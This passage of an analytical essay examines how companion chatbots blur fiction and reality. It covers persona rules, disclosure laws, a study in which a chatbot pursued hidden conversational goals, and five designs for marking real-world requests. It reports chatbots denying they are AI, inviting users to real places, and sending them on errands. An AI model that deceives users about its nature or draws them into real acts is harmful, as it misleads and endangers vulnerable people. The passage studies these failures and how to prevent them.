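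OpenAI has added rules about which stories the model may take part in with teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in December 2025 told the model to refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that the company's safeguards guide the model to take extra care with romantic role-play. A further revision on 18 August 2026 clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. On the same day, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of ChatGPT for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. Refusing a role-play removes the need to judge whether a teenager still takes it for fiction, but the system has to identify the user's age correctly.

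The August revision also clarified what the assistant should do about false or unsupported premises. This could matter as much as any rule on role-play, because a man who addresses a chatbot as his wife relies on such a premise in every message.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses to train its model Claude. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary, quotes the constitution's rule on personas. Claude must not deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona.

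Under that rule, Big sis Billie could not have told Bue that it was real. But it can be hard for a model to judge whether a user is asking "sincerely". A player in a ghost story may have his character ask "Are you real?" and want the ghost to answer in character. Gavalas asked a different question, whether he was in a role-playing game. A model could truthfully tell him that it was an AI without answering that question.

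The companion chatbot "Day" shows how hard it is to judge sincerity. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built Day on a 2025 Claude model and instructed it to present itself as human. When Day mentioned eating leftover pizza, a participant asked how it could do that if it was an AI. Day answered that it wasn't AI, just a friend. The participant knew Day was a chatbot and may have been teasing, in which case the denial was part of the joke. The same exchange would be much more worrying if Bue had asked the question.

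Published rules are also weak evidence of what models do. OpenAI calls its document partly a target and says it isn't claiming its models already follow it perfectly.

In its statement on the Gavalas case, Google describes a different kind of safeguard, saying it designs Gemini to guide users to professional support when they express distress or bring up self-harm. An advantage is that it can work without judging what is fiction. But it depends on signs of distress, so it can miss a user who is cheerfully getting ready to leave because a character sent for him.

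### Notices the character does not write

Even when a model is given rules, it still generates the wording itself. Character.AI displays, separately from the character's messages, a reminder that characters make everything up. Several governments have moved towards requiring notices of this kind.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake one for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is artificial. The operator must also give users it knows are minors a reminder at least every three hours. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and requires timed notices for adults as well as minors. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment in December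 2025.

| Rule | Who gets the notice | When | What it must convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general | Users who could take the chatbot for a human | No fixed interval | The chatbot is artificial |
| California, minors | Users known to be minors | At least every three hours of continuing use | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| New York | All users of AI companions | At the start, though not more than once a day, then at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human |
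| China, December 2025 draft | All users | At first use, at a new login and on signs of dependence | AI generates the content |
| China, December 2025 draft | Users who continue for over two hours | After two hours | Pause |

The intervals suit very long sessions better than short, dangerous ones. Bue's whole transcript ran to about a thousand words, which takes a few minutes to read, so a three-hour timer might never have gone off. He would have seen a notice at the start, but Meta already had one at the top of the chat, and it scrolled out of view. For Gavalas, who exchanged more than a thousand messages on his busiest day, the timer would have gone off several times. Each time, he would have read that Xia wasn't human, which he didn't dispute, since he believed she was a conscious AI.

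A less noticed provision in California's definition of a companion chatbot comes closer to marking where a fiction ends. The definition excludes video game characters that can only talk about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. A blacksmith who talks only about swords and dragons needs no notice, since a player could hardly mistake his errands for real requests, but the exemption no longer applies if he also asks about the player's divorce.

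The Chinese draft would require companion services to offer an easy way out and to stop promptly when the user asks to leave, for example with a button or a keyword. This is similar to a safe word in live role-play, but the service would have a legal duty to obey it. The draft would also rule out a character that responds to a request to leave by grabbing the user's arm. Like any safe word, though, the exit signal helps only users who know they are in a fiction.

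### Do reminders help?

Linnea Laestadius and colleagues argue in an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may do little good and some harm. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, so reminders could encourage them to confide more. Laws that require reminders seem to assume instead that people grow attached to a chatbot because they lose sight of what it is. Someone who feels that a chatbot is their only support may also feel lonelier when told again that it isn't human. In the worst case, the distress could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

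Setzer's case makes the last worry hard to dismiss, since a notice that Daenerys wasn't a person in this world would not have contradicted his idea of joining her in another. But the article is an argument, not a trial of timed notices. Nobody knows how often a reminder makes a lonely person feel worse, or whether the feeling outlasts the notice. Laestadius and colleagues call for research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them.

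The objection also applies mainly to users who already know they are talking to an AI. For someone like Bue, a plain statement that no woman was waiting in New York might have been the most useful sentence in the chat. A timer can't tell these users apart, but the app might be able to if it asked a question such as "Do you think there is a person here?" outside the story and acted on the answer.

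Yun and colleagues tried a different approach, telling users about the goals behind the chatbot's replies. They recruited 22 adults, with an average age of 24, to chat with the chatbot, Day, over about a month. Before each session, one model used the participant's earlier chats to write a profile of them and goals for the conversation. A second model then used this plan to write Day's replies.

Day had two strategies. In one, it kept asking about a subject even when the participant tried to deflect. In the other, it got "bored" and switched subjects. Participants didn't know about these strategies at first. They felt pushed by the persistent Day and thought the "bored" one was deliberately taking over the conversation. One participant said Day had "a mind of its own".

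In interviews afterwards, the researchers gradually showed participants the profiles, strategies and goals. Some felt empowered, while others were disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings. Yun and colleagues therefore recommend "translucent design", which lets users check the chatbot's current goal without requiring them to.

Day's written plan is more useful for telling whether a request is real than another reminder that Day is an AI. The function test looks at what a chatbot's words are for, and there was little evidence of that when the test was applied to Sydney. If Day wrote "I want to know more about how that made you feel", a participant could check the plan to see whether the software had set out to learn more about him.

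The study can't show that such a reveal would keep anyone at home. Participants saw the goals only after the chats, so the researchers couldn't observe what they would have done had they seen them earlier. Day's goals were conversational and didn't require anyone to go anywhere. The sample was also small and young. Disenchantment is a real drawback for users who came for a story, because they may stop if they keep being shown the character's goals.

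### "I am an AI" answers a different question

An instruction can be real even when the listener knows that it comes from a machine. A driver knows that the voice in her navigation app is artificial, but she still turns left when it tells her to, and she expects the junction to be real.

Who is speaking and whether the hearer should act are separate matters, and all four combinations are common.

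| | For the story only | For the hearer to do |
|---|---|---|
| A human speaks | An actor begs another character to flee | A friend asks you to return her library book |
| An AI speaks | A chatbot's wizard sends the user's knight into a crypt | A navigation app tells a driver to turn left |

A user who reads "I am an AI" learns what he is talking to, but not whether a request to act is real or part of the fiction. Bue believed he was talking to a woman, so a truthful answer would probably also have shown him that the invitation wasn't real, since there was no woman in the apartment to visit. Gavalas may have known he was talking to an AI but mistaken its fictional requests for real ones. For him, "I am an AI" even fitted the story, in which an AI needed his help to get a body.

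A useful exit signal therefore has to mention the act, which Gemini's reminders to Gavalas did not. Such a signal is harder to produce, because a person or system has to notice that the character has asked for something the user could really do.

### Five ways to handle one request

Suppose a user is role-playing a detective story with a chatbot character called Inspector Hale. Hale tells him that a forger has hidden a letter behind the atlases in the city library, and that he must go there tonight before it closes at nine. The library is real and does close at nine, but the letter is invented. Typing that he is creeping past the front desk only continues the story, while actually going there would waste his evening and a bus fare.

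Five designs might prevent the second outcome. Four questions help compare them: whether the character can imitate the signal, whether it arrives before the user leaves, whether it lasts beyond one turn, and how much it disrupts the story for people who want to be absorbed in it. Most of the answers are judgements, because the available experiments measured other things, such as how long people stay in a chat or whether a model keeps to its role.

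An AI label under Hale's name is nearly useless here, even though it does well on every criterion. The user has known all along that Hale is an AI. He needs to know whether the letter is part of a game that the company has set up in real libraries, and the label doesn't show that. The app draws the label, so Hale can't forge it, though she can contradict it. It appears before the request and stays there, and hardly anyone would find that it spoils the story.

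The model can supply what is missing by breaking character. It might write, "Stepping out of the story for a moment: I made up the letter, and there's no need to go anywhere." But this raises the problem of Davidson's actor again, because Hale could write the same words. In a detective story, she might write them to keep the letter for herself, and a keen player could take the message as his cue to hurry.

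The timing depends on the model. If the model adds the message to the request, the user reads both together, but if it waits until he mentions his coat, he may already be on the bus. How long the effect lasts is also uncertain. The corrective exchange that Ding and colleagues tried had a lasting effect, but on models, not users, and the effect of Gemini's reminders on Gavalas evidently didn't last. One interruption in an evening seems bearable, but one every few minutes would ruin the story.

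A narrator channel would move that message to a separate panel that Hale's model can't write to. The panel might read, "In the story, Hale sends your character to the library. Nothing is hidden in the real library." Hale could still type "Narrator:" in her own messages, so the user has to know that real narrator messages appear only in the panel. If a second model checks each reply before the app displays it, the warning appears with the request and can stay on screen until the scene ends.

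The second model has to read the story to comment on it, so it might get drawn into the fiction too. Showing it only the latest few messages would reduce that risk, but Moore's team found that fiction can be hard to recognise from a short extract. Many players would probably tolerate a panel, as they do a list of current tasks in a video game, but others would hate being told that nothing is behind the atlases.

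The fourth design prevents the request instead of marking it. Under a rule that characters may request only acts possible inside the story, Hale would have to send the user to an invented library. She would have no signal to imitate, and no warning could come too late. The rule needs careful wording, because a loose reading still permits the original request, since the user's character can visit the city library inside the story. If the rule were instead read as a ban on anything the user could also do in real life, it would forbid "sit down", "stay" and "kiss me", which would rule out most romance.

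A workable version of the rule might forbid requests that include what a person would need to carry them out in the real world, such as a real address, a meeting time or something to buy. This uses Searle's condition that the hearer must be able to do the act. Hale could still live on a real street, as Holmes does, provided she didn't invite anyone there. The rule would have caught the errands to Doral, and also Big sis Billie's invitation if the filter treated "123 Main Street" as a real address.

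This rule would have missed the two cases in which users brought their own plans, because Sarai only approved of Chail's plan and Daenerys's home was invented. A company that relied on this rule alone would be least protected when a user gives an innocent phrase his own meaning.

The company also can't rely on putting the rule in the character's description, because models gradually stop following such descriptions, so software would have to check each reply. The rule would mainly limit people who want stories that take place around them. A walking tour led by a fictional detective needs real streets, and a language tutor playing a Parisian waiter might reasonably tell a student to order her next coffee in French.

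The last design is an internal alarm that reads the model's activations and pauses the story when they suggest drift. Hale can't fake it by writing a particular sentence, and it could act before the user sees her message. It would have to run throughout the conversation. But a model that plays Hale well may look as if it has drifted, and Hale may send the user to the library without any drift, because fictional detectives often send people to libraries. The alarm also monitors only the model, so it may not help when the model is playing its part faithfully but the user has stopped playing.

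Even a low rate of false alarms would disrupt the fiction. If an alarm wrongly flagged one reply in 100, someone who read 300 replies in an evening would be interrupted needlessly about three times. These figures are invented, but probes do mistake harmless fiction for deception.

| Design | Can the character imitate it? | Does it arrive in time? | Does it last? | Cost to immersive fiction | Basis |
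|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | No, but she can contradict it | Yes | While it stays on screen | Very low | Billie's case for the contradiction; otherwise judgement |
| Break in character | Yes | If the model notices soon enough | Uncertain | Moderate, or high if frequent | Experiments on models and the Gavalas log for duration; otherwise judgement |
| Narrator channel | Not in the panel itself | If it checks replies before the user sees them | Yes | Low for some players, high for others | Judgement |
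| Rule on requests | Nothing to imitate | Yes | Only if software enforces it | High for stories in real places, otherwise low | Experiments on fading roles for duration; otherwise judgement |
| Drift alarm | Not by words alone | Possibly | Only while it keeps measuring | Depends on false alarms | Experiments on probes for false alarms; otherwise judgement |

For Hale's request, combining the rule with the narrator channel looks best. The rule would be on by default, but a user who wanted a treasure hunt around the city could switch it off before the story began, while everyone was plainly out of role. The panel would then list each real errand, and the company would make sure that the library was open and a letter was behind the atlases.

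This reverses the usual approach of trying to mark all the fiction. The app would mark only the few requests that the user is really meant to carry out, and anything a character asked for without that mark would be part of the story. The mark could stay reliable, as a safe word does, but it would quickly lose its value if the company also used the panel to sell subscriptions. It would do little to help someone like Bue, who never learned that there was a story, or a user who trusts the character more than the app.

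Researchers could test this without putting anyone at risk. They could invite students to play Hale's story on a campus, assign them at random to one of the five designs or to none, and have Hale send them all to the real library. A librarian would count those who came and ask each whether they had expected to find a letter.
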